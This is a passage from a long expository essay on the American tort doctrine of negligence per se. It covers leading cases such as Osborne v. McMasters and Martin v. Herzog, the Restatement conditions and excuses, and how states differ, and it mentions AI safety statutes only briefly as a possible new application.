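# Negligence per se in American tort law and its application to AI statutes

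## How breaking a statute came to prove negligence

Negligence per se is a rule of American tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Someone who breaks a suitable safety statute without excuse is negligent as a matter of law, and the jury does not separately decide whether the conduct was reasonable. Courts developed the rule in the nineteenth century in suits against druggists, wagon owners and railways, and many of its cases still involve road accidents. It may now have a new use, because American states have begun to pass safety statutes for AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require large developers to describe in writing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Whether a person harmed by an AI system can use a breach of such a law to prove negligence depends on rules that judges developed in older cases, including ones about poison labels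 and carriage lamps.

A plaintiff claiming negligence must prove four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the injury, and the plaintiff suffered damage. A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which by default is the conduct of a reasonable person in the circumstances. Negligence per se concerns breach. Ordinarily, the jury decides what a reasonable person would have done and compares the defendant's conduct with that. When negligence per se applies, the statute sets the standard instead. *Judicial Discretion in Adopting Legislative Standards* (Yowell, 1997) explains that the jury still decides whether the defendant violated the statute and whether the violation caused the accident. *A Rationale of Negligence Per Se*, a note in the Indiana Law Journal, states that negligence per se "does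 not mean liability per se". For example, a druggist who leaves off a required label but hurts nobody owes no damages.

The rule developed alongside negligence itself. Before the later nineteenth century, Yowell writes, a plaintiff generally sued for a particular type of wrong, such as trespass or battery, and courts made no general inquiry into whether the defendant had behaved reasonably. Courts began to make that inquiry while legislatures were passing safety rules to deal with accidents in growing industries and cities. Judges then often had both a vague standard of reasonable care and a precise statute about the same conduct.

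### The unlabelled poison

In Minnesota, a clerk in McMasters's drugstore sold a woman a deadly poison without the "Poison" label that state law required. She took it without knowing what it was and died. Her estate sued the druggist. In *Osborne v. McMasters* (1889), Justice Mitchell wrote that only the skill and earnestness of counsel could have suggested any serious doubt that the druggist was liable.

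The druggist's main defence was nonetheless respectable. He argued that a statute could support a suit for damages only where the common law (the body of rules that judges develop case by case) already allowed one. The common law had never allowed a suit for selling poison without a label, and the labelling statute gave no private right of action, meaning a right for an injured person to sue for its violation. He concluded that the estate had no legal basis for its suit.

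Mitchell rejected this argument because the estate was suing for negligence, and the common law already allowed anyone injured by another's negligence to sue. Negligence is the breach of a legal duty, and he thought it "immaterial" whether the duty came from the common law or from a statute passed to protect others. Common-law principles ordinarily determine how much care a defendant owes, but here the statute fixed it, so a violation was "conclusive evidence of negligence, or, in other words, negligence per se". The estate still had to show that the violation proximately caused the death. McMasters also argued that only the clerk, who had committed the crime, could be liable. This argument failed because an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work.

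Mitchell cited only one authority for the general rule, his own court's decision in *Bott v. Pratt* (1885). A driver delivering wood in St. Paul had left his horses unhitched in the street while he asked where to take the load. They bolted and ran into the plaintiff's wagon. A city ordinance required drivers to hitch their teams or have someone hold them. The owners answered that the horses were gentle and had never run away before. Justice Vanderburgh accepted that a jury could have weighed this in an ordinary negligence action, but he held that it did not excuse a breach of the ordinance. He called the rule he was applying a common-law rule. He also allowed defendants more defenses than Mitchell's word "conclusive" suggests. They could show that the accident happened without their fault, or that obeying would have changed nothing, as when a train's bell stays silent but the plaintiff already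 knows the train is coming.

In *Osborne*, Mitchell declined to decide whether selling unlabelled poison was negligent at common law, because he considered the question "immaterial". It may matter a good deal. Forell (1990), in *The Statutory Duty Action in Tort*, distinguishes between a court that uses a statute to sharpen an existing negligence action and a court that allows a claim the common law had refused. Her example is a tenant who falls on a defective stair in a state whose common law shields landlords from such suits. A judge who lets the tenant recover because a statute required repairs has changed the law of duty, and Forell thinks the judge should do so openly and not call it negligence per se. Mitchell did not separate the two situations, but the facts of *Osborne* probably did not require him to. In the same year, a Missouri Court of Appeals judge wrote in another case about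 an unlabelled drug that he would have found a dealer negligent for selling a deadly poison that way even without a statute. If he was right, McMasters already owed his customer a duty of care, and the statute only settled what that duty required.

### The buggy without lights

On the evening of 21 August 1915, William Martin was driving a horse-drawn buggy toward Tarrytown, New York, with his wife Elizabeth beside him. Samuel Herzog's car, coming the other way, hit them, and Martin died. The buggy had no lights, though the state Highway Law required them at that hour. Elizabeth Martin sued for her husband's death, alleging that Herzog had failed to keep to the right of the centre of the road, as the Highway Law also required.

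The plaintiff's husband had therefore broken the lighting statute, and the defendant relied on the breach. At that time contributory negligence, meaning carelessness by the injured person that helped to cause the injury, barred recovery altogether, so the missing lamp could defeat the whole claim. The trial judge told the jury that any such negligence by Martin, "no matter how slight", required a verdict for Herzog. Most states now reduce damages in proportion to fault instead.

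The judge told the jurors that they could consider the missing lamp, but that it did not necessarily make Martin negligent. Herzog's lawyers asked him to call it prima facie evidence of contributory negligence, meaning evidence sufficient for that finding unless rebutted. He refused. At the plaintiff's request, he then added that driving without a light "is not negligence in itself". The jury found for Elizabeth Martin, but an intermediate court ordered a new trial.

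In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), Benjamin Cardozo wrote for six of the seven judges of the New York Court of Appeals and agreed that the instructions were wrong. He held that the unexcused omission of the lights was negligence in itself, not just evidence of it. The legislature required lights to protect other travellers, and Herzog was one of them. "Jurors have no dispensing power by which they may relax the duty", Cardozo wrote. He compared the trial judge's instruction to telling jurors they were free to decide whether an employer was at fault for omitting a safety device that the law required for workers.

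Cardozo then warned against confusing negligence with causation. Driving without lights makes a defendant liable only if the lack of lights caused the accident, and it bars a plaintiff from recovering damages only if the lack of lights at least contributed to it. When a car hits an unlit buggy more than an hour after sundown, a jury may infer the connection. The person who broke the statute can rebut that inference by showing the road was so bright that a lamp would have added nothing. Elizabeth Martin said the road was that bright, citing moonlight, an electric street lamp and the beams of Herzog's own car. Cardozo doubted that her evidence was enough and left the point undecided. The New York Court of Appeals gave final judgment for Herzog under a stipulation between the parties, so no second jury heard the case.

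Judge Hogan's dissent said little against the rule about statutes and focused on the majority's treatment of causation. The jury had accepted that Herzog was on the wrong side of the road and the Martins at the far edge of their own. An electric light stood about forty-two feet from the point of collision. A woman on her porch could see Martin's body on the grass forty feet away, and Herzog had told the coroner that the road was "fairly light". Hogan argued that the jury could conclude from these facts that Herzog would have hit the buggy even if it had carried a lamp. The trial judge had already told the jury to find for Herzog if even the slightest negligence by Martin contributed to the accident. The instruction that Herzog's lawyers wanted did not mention proximate cause, and Hogan accused the majority of "substituting form and phrases for substance".

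Hogan's reading of the evidence seems stronger than Cardozo's. Cardozo wrote that "on the undisputed facts" the collision came from a failure to see, but the witnesses had disagreed about how dark it was and which side of the road the car was on. The instruction was still faulty. The jurors might have found for Elizabeth Martin on the proper ground that a lamp would have made no difference, or on the improper ground that a missing lamp was a trivial fault, and nobody could tell which from the verdict.

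### Why borrow a statute that is silent on damages?

Neither the poison law nor the lighting law, as the courts described them, provided for a suit by an injured person. Some judges took such silence to rule out a civil remedy. In 1914 a New Jersey court, quoted in *A Rationale of Negligence Per Se*, observed that the legislature could have added a civil remedy to a penal statute but had not, and that the court had "no right to supply such omission". Mitchell's reasoning in *Osborne* partly answers this objection, because the remedy comes from the common law and the statute supplies only the standard. Forell adds that legislatures passing criminal or regulatory statutes usually do not address civil liability in any way a court could detect. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they wished to exclude it, though a court still needs a reason to borrow the statute's standard.

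Professor Ezra Thayer gave the classic reason in *Public Wrong and Private Action* (1914). The standard of care is the conduct of a reasonable person, and a reasonable person does not break the law. Thayer called the contrary view "an unjust reproach to our old friend the ordinary prudent man", in a passage that Yowell quotes. A court that lets the jury decide whether breaking the statute was negligent invites it to approve of someone who trusted his own foresight over the legislature's about the very danger the statute was meant to prevent.

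Both cases fit this argument well. Nobody in *Osborne* suggested why a careful druggist would leave the word "Poison" off a deadly poison. Elizabeth Martin defended the missing lamp by arguing that the road was bright enough without it, which is the private judgment that Thayer thought the statute had ruled out. Cardozo's reasoning is close to Thayer's. He wrote that to omit "willfully or heedlessly" a safeguard that the law prescribes to protect someone else's life is to fall short of the diligence that people in organized society owe each other.

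Critics object that careful people sometimes break rules, and Yowell collects their examples. Driving at 60 miles an hour where the limit is 55 is not inherently unreasonable, and a legislature that sets a small fine for it may not have meant to expose the driver to ruinous damages. A Texas driver met a red arrow, apparently the only such signal in the state's history, and took it to mean "go". The jury found that she had not been negligent, an appeals court held that she was negligent as a matter of law, and the Texas Supreme Court had to stretch the list of excuses to restore the verdict. Breaking a rule can also be safer than following it. A Rhode Island court wrote in 1906 that it may be "the highest care" for a driver to turn left where the rule of the road prescribes right. Clarence Morris, an early critic of Thayer, concluded that if the criminal law punishes people who are not at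 fault, using it to define negligence produces liability without fault.

Thayer's defenders can answer that the rule reaches only unexcused violations. Cardozo was careful to include the word "unexcused", and he expressly set aside the person who fails to comply through unavoidable accident. This answer works, but once the law admits that some violations are reasonable, Thayer's premise changes from "reasonable people obey the law" to "reasonable people obey the law unless they have a good enough reason". Juries used to decide whether the reason was good enough. The rule now just takes most of that question away from them, and Thayer's picture of the prudent man does not explain why a legislature should decide it instead.

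Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, argues that courts don't have to use a statute that is silent on civil liability, but choose to defer to it when the legislature has already made a policy judgment that the negligence claim also requires. Under his statement of the ordinary standard of care, a person must take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is reasonable in light of *PL*, the probability of a loss and its size. In *Osborne*, the burden was labeling a package and the loss was a death. By requiring the label, the legislature had decided that the precaution was worth taking, and a court that defers adopts that decision instead of asking a jury to make it again.

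Geistfeld takes the reasons for deferring to the legislature from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of common-law rules. They concern institutions more than the character of the prudent man. It would be awkward for a court to call conduct reasonable when the legislature has made it unlawful. The legislature also represents the whole community, unlike a single jury. And when the same conduct recurs, leaving each case to a separate jury is expensive, treats like cases differently, and leaves people unsure what to do. That uncertainty matters for carriage lamps, for example, because every driver on a dark road needs to know whether the others will carry one.

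An older objection is that the jury should decide the standard of care. The law professor Charles Lowndes argued in 1932 that a judge who takes that decision from the jury is creating a statutory claim and calling it negligence. But *A Rationale of Negligence Per Se* points out that judges in ordinary negligence cases also take questions from the jury once the answer has become clear enough, and Lowndes did not object to that. His objection is stronger when the statute is obscure or out of date. For example, courts have used a speed limit of six miles an hour to find a driver negligent at seven, although that limit no longer reflects anyone's judgment about danger.

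Deference also accounts for the red arrow and the safer left turn better than Thayer does. Geistfeld explains excuses by reasoning that a legislature writes for the usual case. Where the circumstances are so unusual that obeying would be more dangerous, the legislature has made no judgment for the court to defer to. The same reasoning explains why Cardozo could be strict about breach in *Martin* and still leave causation open. New York's legislature had decided that buggies needed lights, but not whether a lamp would have saved William Martin from a car on the wrong side of the road. Hogan could therefore have accepted all of Geistfeld's theory and still dissented.

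*Osborne* is the harder test because Mitchell did not address whether the druggist already owed his customer a duty of care. If he did, the court needed the legislature's judgment only on what careful selling involved. If he did not, Geistfeld would also require the statute to resolve whatever policy concern had kept the common law from recognising a duty. Ordinances that make owners clear snow from the public pavement outside their property often fail this requirement. Courts had refused to impose such a duty because winter weather made it impracticable to perform, and an ordinance that enlists owners to help the city does not resolve that concern. A pedestrian who slips can therefore prove the violation and still lose. Vanderburgh had drawn the same distinction in *Bott*, contrasting the hitching ordinance, which protected travellers on the street, with snow ordinances, under which the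 owner owed a duty only to the city.

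## Deciding whether a statute sets the standard of care

As with the snow ordinances, a judge first decides whether a violated law sets the standard of care. That decision has several steps, and a claim can fail at any of them.

The judge first decides whether the law covers the defendant's conduct. CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* reprints a 2011 ruling in a suit by Kevin McCarthy, a self-employed technician whose ladder slid as he climbed it to repair the roof of a New Hampshire restaurant. He cited a state statute on ladders, but it bound only public employers. He also cited a state labour regulation. His claim under the regulation survived the 2011 ruling but failed a few months later because the regulation did not apply to independent contractors working for private businesses. He still had an ordinary negligence claim about grease on the pavement behind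 the kitchen.

### Whom and what the statute protects

If the law covers the conduct, the judge considers its purpose. Under section 286 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a court "may adopt" a statute's requirements as the standard of conduct of a reasonable person if the statute aims, at least in part, to protect (1) a class of people that includes the plaintiff and (2) the interest at stake, such as bodily safety or property, against (3) the kind of harm that occurred and (4) the particular hazard that produced it. The Supreme Court of Wyoming's *Short v. Spring Creek Ranch, Inc.* (1987) quotes the section in full.

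Section 288 lists statutes that a court "will not" adopt because they serve only other purposes. Several entries are the reverse of the four purposes, such as the entry for statutes that protect only a class of people other than the plaintiff's. Another covers laws that require private people to perform a service the government owes the public. Courts usually see the snow ordinances this way. Under section 287, a penalty provision, such as a fine, does not ordinarily affect liability for negligence.

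The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) reduces the four purposes to two conditions. Under section 14, a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is "designed to protect against the type of accident the actor's conduct causes" and the victim is in the class the statute is designed to protect.

The standard example of an accident that the statute was not meant to prevent is an English case, *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). Yowell recounts that a shipowner carrying the plaintiff's sheep failed to keep them in pens, which an order under the Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869 required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. The court assumed that this failure caused the loss but ruled against the plaintiff. Chief Baron Kelly explained, in an extract published by the law reporter ICLR, that Parliament had passed the Act "merely for sanitary purposes", to stop infected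 animals from giving disease to others.

*Gorris* also shows why section 286 separates the harm from the hazard. The owner of the sheep arguably belonged to the protected class, his property was arguably the protected interest, and disease could also have killed the sheep. He lost because the order was meant to prevent disease, and the sheep were lost to the sea. The result depends on how broadly a court describes the purpose, because a judge who thought the order protected livestock at sea would have found for the owner. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of a broader purpose in the statute's text or history, though under section 286 that purpose can be secondary.

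The class of people a law protects can be just as narrow. Melanne Civic fell on a "handicap ramp" outside a car-repair shop in Washington, D.C., where her expert found a gap of two to three inches that breached the building code. The jury found the shop and its landlord negligent, but it also found Civic negligent, which barred her claim. In the District, negligence per se can remove that bar when a law gives extra protection to people who are likely to be careless. The appeals court ruled in 2019 that the general building code was not such a law. It left open whether a plaintiff with a disability could have relied on the same provision.

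Even when a statute is meant to protect the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered, a violation may not show how carefully the defendant behaved. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman in Utica, New York, went to a chiropractor for laryngitis and was paralysed after the ninth treatment. He had no licence to practise medicine, so treating her was a crime. The trial judge told the jurors they could count the violation as some evidence of negligence, and they awarded her $10,000. The New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial.

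The majority agreed that the licensing law protected patients, but thought the danger it addressed was unskilled treatment. A licence certifies skill without adding to it, so the missing licence had done her no harm if the chiropractor had treated her as a careful, qualified practitioner would. If he had not, she could prove it from his training and from what he did to her neck and spine. The majority conceded that he could not have injured her if he had obeyed the law by not practising, but it did not think this connection was enough.

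The dissenting judge found it strange to hold the man to the standard of a licensed physician when the legislature had forbidden him to practise at all. Licensing exists because patients cannot test a practitioner's knowledge themselves. This objection is much stronger against someone who could not have passed the examination than against a competent doctor who forgot to register, but the majority's rule requires the patient to prove bad treatment in both cases. New York's legislature later moved towards the dissent. Under section 4504(d) of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules, unauthorised medical practice that causes an injury is prima facie evidence of negligence. Where no such provision exists, the reasoning in *Brown* makes it harder for a plaintiff to rely on a failure to register or obtain approval, because she has to show what compliance would have changed.

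### "May adopt" and "is negligent"

Under the Second Restatement, a court can decline to adopt a statute as the standard of care even if it satisfies all four purposes. The official commentary, as Yowell quotes it, describes the decision as "purely a judicial one", though refusals are expected to be "relatively infrequent" and may involve obsolete or unreasonable laws. Section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* does not mention this choice and provides that someone who meets its conditions "is negligent". A judge who follows that wording but does not want to apply the statute needs another ground for rejecting it, such as that the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty or had an excuse.

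The difference is probably smaller in practice. Neither Restatement binds a court, and Geistfeld finds one line of cases in which plaintiffs lose despite meeting the standard conditions, and another in which they win without meeting them. The main effect of the newer wording is that once a statute meets the conditions, it is the defendant who has to explain why it should not set the standard of care.

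A Wyoming case shows how broad the older discretion can be. Clarence and Janet Short collided with a snowplough on a ranch road, and the jury divided the fault equally, so they recovered nothing. They appealed the trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury that breaking a traffic statute was negligence per se. The Supreme Court of Wyoming wrote that it did not have to adopt a statute even when all four purposes fit, and that a statutory standard is unsuitable where the facts are a "conglomeration of circumstances". But it decided the appeal on narrower grounds. The Shorts had supplied no trial transcript, and their proposed instruction covered only the defendants' violations, although Clarence Short might have broken the same rules.

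Justice Urbigkit agreed with the result but rightly complained that nobody could tell how the court treats statutes that fall between the "may" of section 286 and the "will not" of section 288. The phrase "conglomeration of circumstances" describes most road accidents, so it does not help a lawyer predict which statutes the court will adopt.

### Definite conduct and the Texas factors

Other courts have structured this discretion more. The supreme courts of Ohio and Alaska, whose decisions the Supreme Court of Wyoming reviewed, adopt a statute as the standard of care only if it requires or forbids specific conduct. A rule that drivers must hitch their horses or carry a lamp qualifies, but a statute that requires reasonable care does not, because the jury would still have to decide what was reasonable. Alaska's court also declines to use traffic laws that are irrational or so obscure that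 the public does not know them.

The Supreme Court of Texas developed a longer list of factors in *Perry v. S.N. and S.N.* (1998). Two parents alleged that a man who ran a day-care centre with his wife had abused their children. They sued three of the couple's friends, alleging that the friends had watched him abuse children who attended the centre and told nobody. Under Texas law, anyone who has "cause to believe" that a child has been or may be abused, and who knowingly fails to report it, commits a misdemeanour.

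The court agreed that the statute protected these children and aimed to prevent this harm. Courts in Ohio and Michigan had read similar laws as protecting only the particular child whom the defendant suspected was a victim, but the friends had reason to fear for every child at the centre. The court nevertheless refused to adopt the statute. It considered five factors as guides to whether liability would be "fair, workable, and wise":

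- **Source of the duty.** Drivers already owe other travellers reasonable care, so a traffic law only makes that duty more precise. The common law generally imposes no duty to protect someone from a third person's crime, so the friends' duty would have come from the reporting law alone.
- **Clear notice.** An eyewitness plainly has cause to believe that abuse is happening. Someone who has heard a rumour or noticed an ambiguous symptom may not know whether the law requires a report.
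- **Liability without fault.** This factor favoured the parents, because the statute punishes only people who knowingly fail to report.
- **Disproportionate damages.** The abuser faced between five and ninety-nine years in prison, while a witness who kept silent faced at most six months and a $2,000 fine. Negligence per se could have made the witness pay for everything the abuser did.
- **Directness.** Two independent actors stood between the friends' silence and the injuries: the abuser, and the agency that would have received the report.

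The factors about duty and directness justify the decision. The notice factor is less persuasive because these defendants allegedly saw the abuse, and the doubt about when the law required a report concerned people who had not. The court replied that it had to consider the statute's full reach because the legislature had not limited it to eyewitnesses. But in an earlier case, *Rudes v. Gottschalk* (quoted in Yowell), the same court had claimed the power to adopt whatever part of a criminal statute it found appropriate. It could have used that power to adopt the reporting law as the standard of care only for eyewitnesses. The parents would still have needed a tort duty, but the court did not consider whether to create one because they had not appealed the dismissal of their ordinary negligence claim.

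The Supreme Court of Texas noted that most other states with similar reporting laws had also refused to treat a failure to report as negligence per se, although courts in California, Ohio and Tennessee had treated it that way.

### When the statute gives no right to sue

None of these steps requires the statute to create a private right of action. If they did, the doctrine would be of little use, because a plaintiff with such a right can sue under the statute directly. The federal Gun Control Act of 1968 bars dealers from selling handguns to anyone under twenty-one. *Tort Law is State Law* (Kritchevsky 2010) cites decisions that the Act gives injured people no right to sue, and others that treat a violation as negligence per se under the law of Arizona, Delaware and Georgia. These decisions are consistent because, as Mitchell explained in *Osborne*, the negligence claim comes from the common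 law.

A statute's lack of a private right of action matters more when the defendant owed no common-law duty, because the court would then be creating a new claim. Under section 874A of the Second Restatement of Torts, as quoted in a Wisconsin opinion in the legal database vLex, a court may supply a remedy that a protective statute lacks if the remedy would further the statute's purpose and is needed to make the statute effective.

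A statute that expressly denies a private right of action is harder to interpret than one that is silent on the question. On a narrow reading, the denial rules out only claims under the statute itself, not negligence claims. On a broader reading, the legislature wanted only public officials to enforce the statute, and a court that borrows its standard lets private plaintiffs enforce it indirectly. The narrow reading fits the wording better, and a legislature that wants the broader result can say so. California's consumer privacy statute, for example, provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action "under any other law".

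Courts have divided over a related clause in the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act, which provides that the Act does not enlarge or diminish the common-law rights and duties of employers and employees. The judge in McCarthy's case followed a federal appeals court's ruling that violations of the Act's regulations cannot support negligence per se, although New Hampshire's supreme court had not decided the point. In *Teal v. E.I. DuPont de Nemours* (1984), another federal appeals court, applying Tennessee law, let a contractor's employee, who had also fallen from a ladder, use the doctrine. The *Teal* view is easier to defend where the defendant already owed a duty of care, because the regulation then changes only how the plaintiff proves a breach.

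### Regulations, federal law and private standards

Courts generally treat agency regulations and city ordinances like statutes. Most do the same with federal law. Kritchevsky traces the practice to an 1876 Alabama decision about cotton shipments. Both the commentary to the Third Restatement and the United States Supreme Court have described it as common.

Kritchevsky thinks it is wrong for state courts to treat the violation of a federal statute as negligence per se. State courts defer to a legislature because it represents the community, but Congress does not make state policy and has no power to rewrite a state's tort law. Suppose a dealer violates federal law by selling a handgun to an eighteen-year-old, who accidentally shoots a friend, in a state with no laws restricting gun sales. A court that calls the dealer negligent per se is enforcing a judgment that the state legislature never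 made and may not share. Kritchevsky would let the jury weigh the federal violation as evidence, and would treat it as negligence per se only if the state legislature had expressly adopted the federal policy.

Her argument is a good reason not to adopt federal standards automatically, but a weaker reason never to adopt them. State courts can choose whether to borrow a federal rule, and a court that borrows one is still making state law. A state's silence is also poor evidence that it disagrees with Congress, because a state has less reason to ban a sale that federal law already bans. Her argument is strongest where a state has considered the same conduct and decided to permit it.

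Safety codes written by private bodies normally count only as evidence, like industry custom. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) gives the example of a child who drowns in a hotel's unfenced pool. A hotel that broke a fencing law is generally negligent per se, but one that ignored only a trade association's guideline can still argue that it acted reasonably. Once a legislative body adopts a private code, however, courts treat the code as law. McCarthy tried to use the International Building Code as law because a New Hampshire statute had incorporated it, but he raised the point too late.

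Kritchevsky doubts that the line between law and custom makes sense. By her account, the first negligence per se case, *Simpson v. Hand* (1841), involved no statute. A Pennsylvania court faulted the defendant for anchoring a ship at night in a busy waterway without the customary lights. The experts who write a safety code may also understand the danger better than legislators do. She concludes that a legislature's rule deserves special treatment only if the legislature meant to change tort law, and that its silence cannot show that intent. Otherwise, she thinks juries should weigh violations of law as evidence of negligence.

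Geistfeld's theory of deference is one reply, because it does not require the legislature to have thought about lawsuits. A trade association, unlike a legislature, has no authority to decide for the public, and its members may prefer a standard that is cheap to meet. But the reply works less well when a legislature adopts a private code wholesale, because the legislators may never have considered the provision the plaintiff relies on.

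## What a violation proves and what excuses it

Once a judge adopts a statute as the standard of care, the effect of breaking it depends on the state. Most states treat an unexcused violation as negligence per se. Kritchevsky cites the reporters of the Third Restatement, who found the rule in a "strong majority" of jurisdictions. Some states apply a rebuttable presumption, under which a violation counts as breach unless the defendant shows otherwise. A smaller group treats a violation as evidence of negligence, which the jury weighs with the other evidence. The count is somewhat imprecise because some states, including California, call their rule negligence per se but apply it as a presumption.

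### Who decides, and what the jury hears

New York uses two of these approaches. In *Martin v. Herzog*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se*, Cardozo held that breaking the state's lighting statute was negligence in itself. But he noted that New York courts treated breaking a similar local ordinance as only evidence of negligence, because they were reluctant to let boards, councils and "other subordinate officials" create new rights to sue. He acknowledged the criticism that an ordinance is also a law, and left open whether the distinction was too deeply rooted to abandon. Under that rule, a plaintiff has a stronger case if the state legislature enacted a requirement than if a city council enacted the same one.

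California makes no such distinction. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*, a court presumes that a person failed to use due care if he violated a statute, ordinance or regulation and the violation proximately caused the injury. The plaintiff and the accident must also be of the kinds the law was meant to cover. The judge decides that question, and the jury normally decides violation and causation. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), jurors who find both "must find" the violator negligent unless they also find an excuse. If they find no violation or accept an excuse, they must still decide whether the conduct was negligent under the ordinary standard of care. Under the Council's companion instruction, *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* (2025), the violator must prove the excuse.

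Michigan's presumption comes from *Zeni v. Anderson* (1976). One morning in March 1969, Eleanor Zeni, a nurse, was walking to work with her back to the traffic. She had avoided the snow-covered pavement and was following a well-used path in the roadway when Karen Anderson's car hit her. Anderson relied on a statute that forbids pedestrians to walk on the main part of a road that has a pavement. The Michigan Supreme Court held that violating such a statute establishes a prima facie case of negligence, and that the jury decides whether the violator has a legally sufficient excuse. If the jury finds one, the ordinary standard of reasonable care applies.

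The court chose this approach as a middle course. It thought that holding a careful person liable despite a reasonable excuse amounted to strict liability (liability without fault), and that treating a violation as only evidence of negligence gave the legislature too little respect. Michigan does, however, treat violations of ordinances and agency regulations as only evidence of negligence. The rule for statutes still stands. The Michigan Supreme Court cited *Zeni* for the rebuttable presumption in *McDuffie v Neal* (2025), a case about a truck with faulty turn signals.

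Massachusetts is the older example of the evidence approach. In *Bourne v. Whitman*, its high court wrote that violating a criminal statute is "evidence of negligence" as to the consequences the statute was intended to prevent. The dissenting judge in *Brown v. Shyne* quoted this passage. In 1976 the Michigan Supreme Court counted only four states on a leading treatise's list of those taking this approach to statutes: Massachusetts, Maryland, New Jersey and Arkansas. The court suspected that Maryland used a presumption instead.

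Washington's legislature adopted the evidence approach in 1986. Until then, as the court explained in *Mathis v. Ammons*, a plaintiff there could win by proving a violation, proximate cause and damages. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 5.40.050 Breach of duty*, a violation of a statute, ordinance or administrative rule is not negligence per se, but the jury may consider it as evidence. The section keeps negligence per se for four subjects:

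- electrical fire safety
- the use of smoke alarms
- the sterilisation of needles and other precautions against disease in tattooing, piercing and similar work
- driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs

FindLaw's *Washington Revised Code Title 5. Evidence § 5.40.050. Breach of duty* gives the same text as of January 2025. A legislature can therefore choose the effect of a violation for each subject, though most leave that choice to the courts.

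Under the evidence approach, the jury instruction is much weaker than California's "must find". In the Wyoming snowplough case, the trial judge told jurors that they could consider a violation "together with all the other facts and circumstances in evidence", according to the Supreme Court of Wyoming. A lawyer in an unfamiliar state should read the instruction rather than rely on the label. Illinois Courts, for example, describe the violation of a safety law as "prima facie evidence" of negligence, which could fit either a presumption or the evidence approach.

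### An unlit trailer under each approach

Suppose a trucking company leaves a trailer beside a highway at night without the lights that a state statute requires. A driver runs into it and suffers $200,000 in losses. The jury finds her 25% at fault for speeding, and the state reduces damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault. If the company is liable, it pays 75% of $200,000, or $150,000.

The table gives her award under four sets of findings, assuming that she proves no other carelessness by the company and that the first two approaches put the burden of proving an excuse on the violator.

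| What the jury finds | Negligence per se | Rebuttable presumption | Evidence of negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company thought the street lamps made lights unnecessary | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 or $0 |
| The company says the lights failed without warning, and the evidence is evenly balanced | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| The lights failed despite a careful inspection | $0 | $0 | $0 |
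| The driver would have hit a lit trailer too | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the company relied on the street lamps, the evidence approach lets the jury find that reasonable. The other two approaches do not, because disagreeing with the statute is no excuse. If the evidence about the lights is evenly balanced, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The company loses in California, where it has to prove its excuse, but wins in Washington, where the driver has to prove that the company was careless.

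Negligence per se and the presumption give the same awards here because both allow excuses. If a court applied negligence per se without accepting the careful inspection as an excuse, the awards would differ, and the driver would receive $150,000. They could also differ if a presumption state accepted a wider range of excuses than a negligence per se state. In New York, the source of the lighting rule would also matter, because a city ordinance would move the case to the evidence column.

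The plaintiff has to prove causation under every approach. In *McDuffie*, a driver was killed while trying to pass a turning truck on the right. A police officer who inspected the truck six days later reported that its turn signals lit but did not blink. The court held that a jury could find causation because the driver might have taken the steady light as a sign that the truck was stopping. A violation that merely puts someone at the scene is not enough. In an 1882 case in Open Casebook, a New York woman was riding in a carriage on a Sunday, in breach of a Sunday-observance law, when a pile of earth left by the city overturned it. The city argued that she would have been safe if she had obeyed the law and stayed at home. The court let her recover because her disobedience had not contributed to the accident in any relevant sense.

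The 25% reduction also applies under every approach, because the company's violation does not determine whether the driver was careful. If she violated a statute by speeding, the state's rule about violations applies to her too.

### The two lists of excuses

Under both Restatements, an excused violation is not negligence. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Restatement 6.04* lists the five excuses in section 288A of the Second Restatement, and the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* lists the five in section 15 of the Third. The letters below show the excuses' original order.

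| Excuse | Second Restatement, § 288A | Third Restatement, § 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | (a) The violation is reasonable because of the person's incapacity | (a) It is reasonable in light of childhood, physical disability or physical incapacitation |
| Ignorance | (b) The person neither knows nor should know of the occasion for compliance | (c) The person neither knows nor should know the facts that make the statute apply |
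| Attempted compliance | (c) The person cannot comply despite reasonable diligence or care | (b) The person uses reasonable care in trying to comply |
| Emergency | (d) The person faces an emergency not caused by their own misconduct | No separate excuse |
| Confusion | No separate excuse | (d) The violation is due to the confusing way the requirements are presented to the public |
| Greater danger | (e) Complying would risk more harm to the person or others | (e) Complying would risk more physical harm to the person or others |

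The Third Restatement has no emergency excuse, but its other excuses cover some emergencies. A driver who swerves into the wrong lane to avoid a child can rely on greater danger, and one whose sound tyre bursts can rely on attempted compliance. The change to incapacity may matter more, because the older wording could cover someone who lacked the mental capacity to be negligent, while the newer wording mentions only childhood and physical conditions. The newer wording also makes clear that the ignorance excuse covers ignorance of facts, not of the law. A driver who does not know that a tail light has just gone out may have an excuse, but one who did not know that the law required a tail light does not. Section 288A expressly allows for other excuses, but section 15 has no such wording.

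### Trying to comply

Almost any defendant can claim to have been careful, so the excuse for attempted compliance could make the doctrine ineffective if courts read it loosely. They have limited it by asking whether the defendant was careful in trying to obey the law. California courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a person of ordinary prudence "who desired to comply with the law" would have done, a test that comes from *Alarid v. Vanier* (1958) and is now in section 669. The Judicial Council of California advises judges to give the jury instruction on this excuse only in special cases, and only with evidence that the defendant tried to comply. One of its examples is a railway that must keep its fences clear of snow but cannot dig them out for three days after a blizzard, despite prompt and reasonable work.

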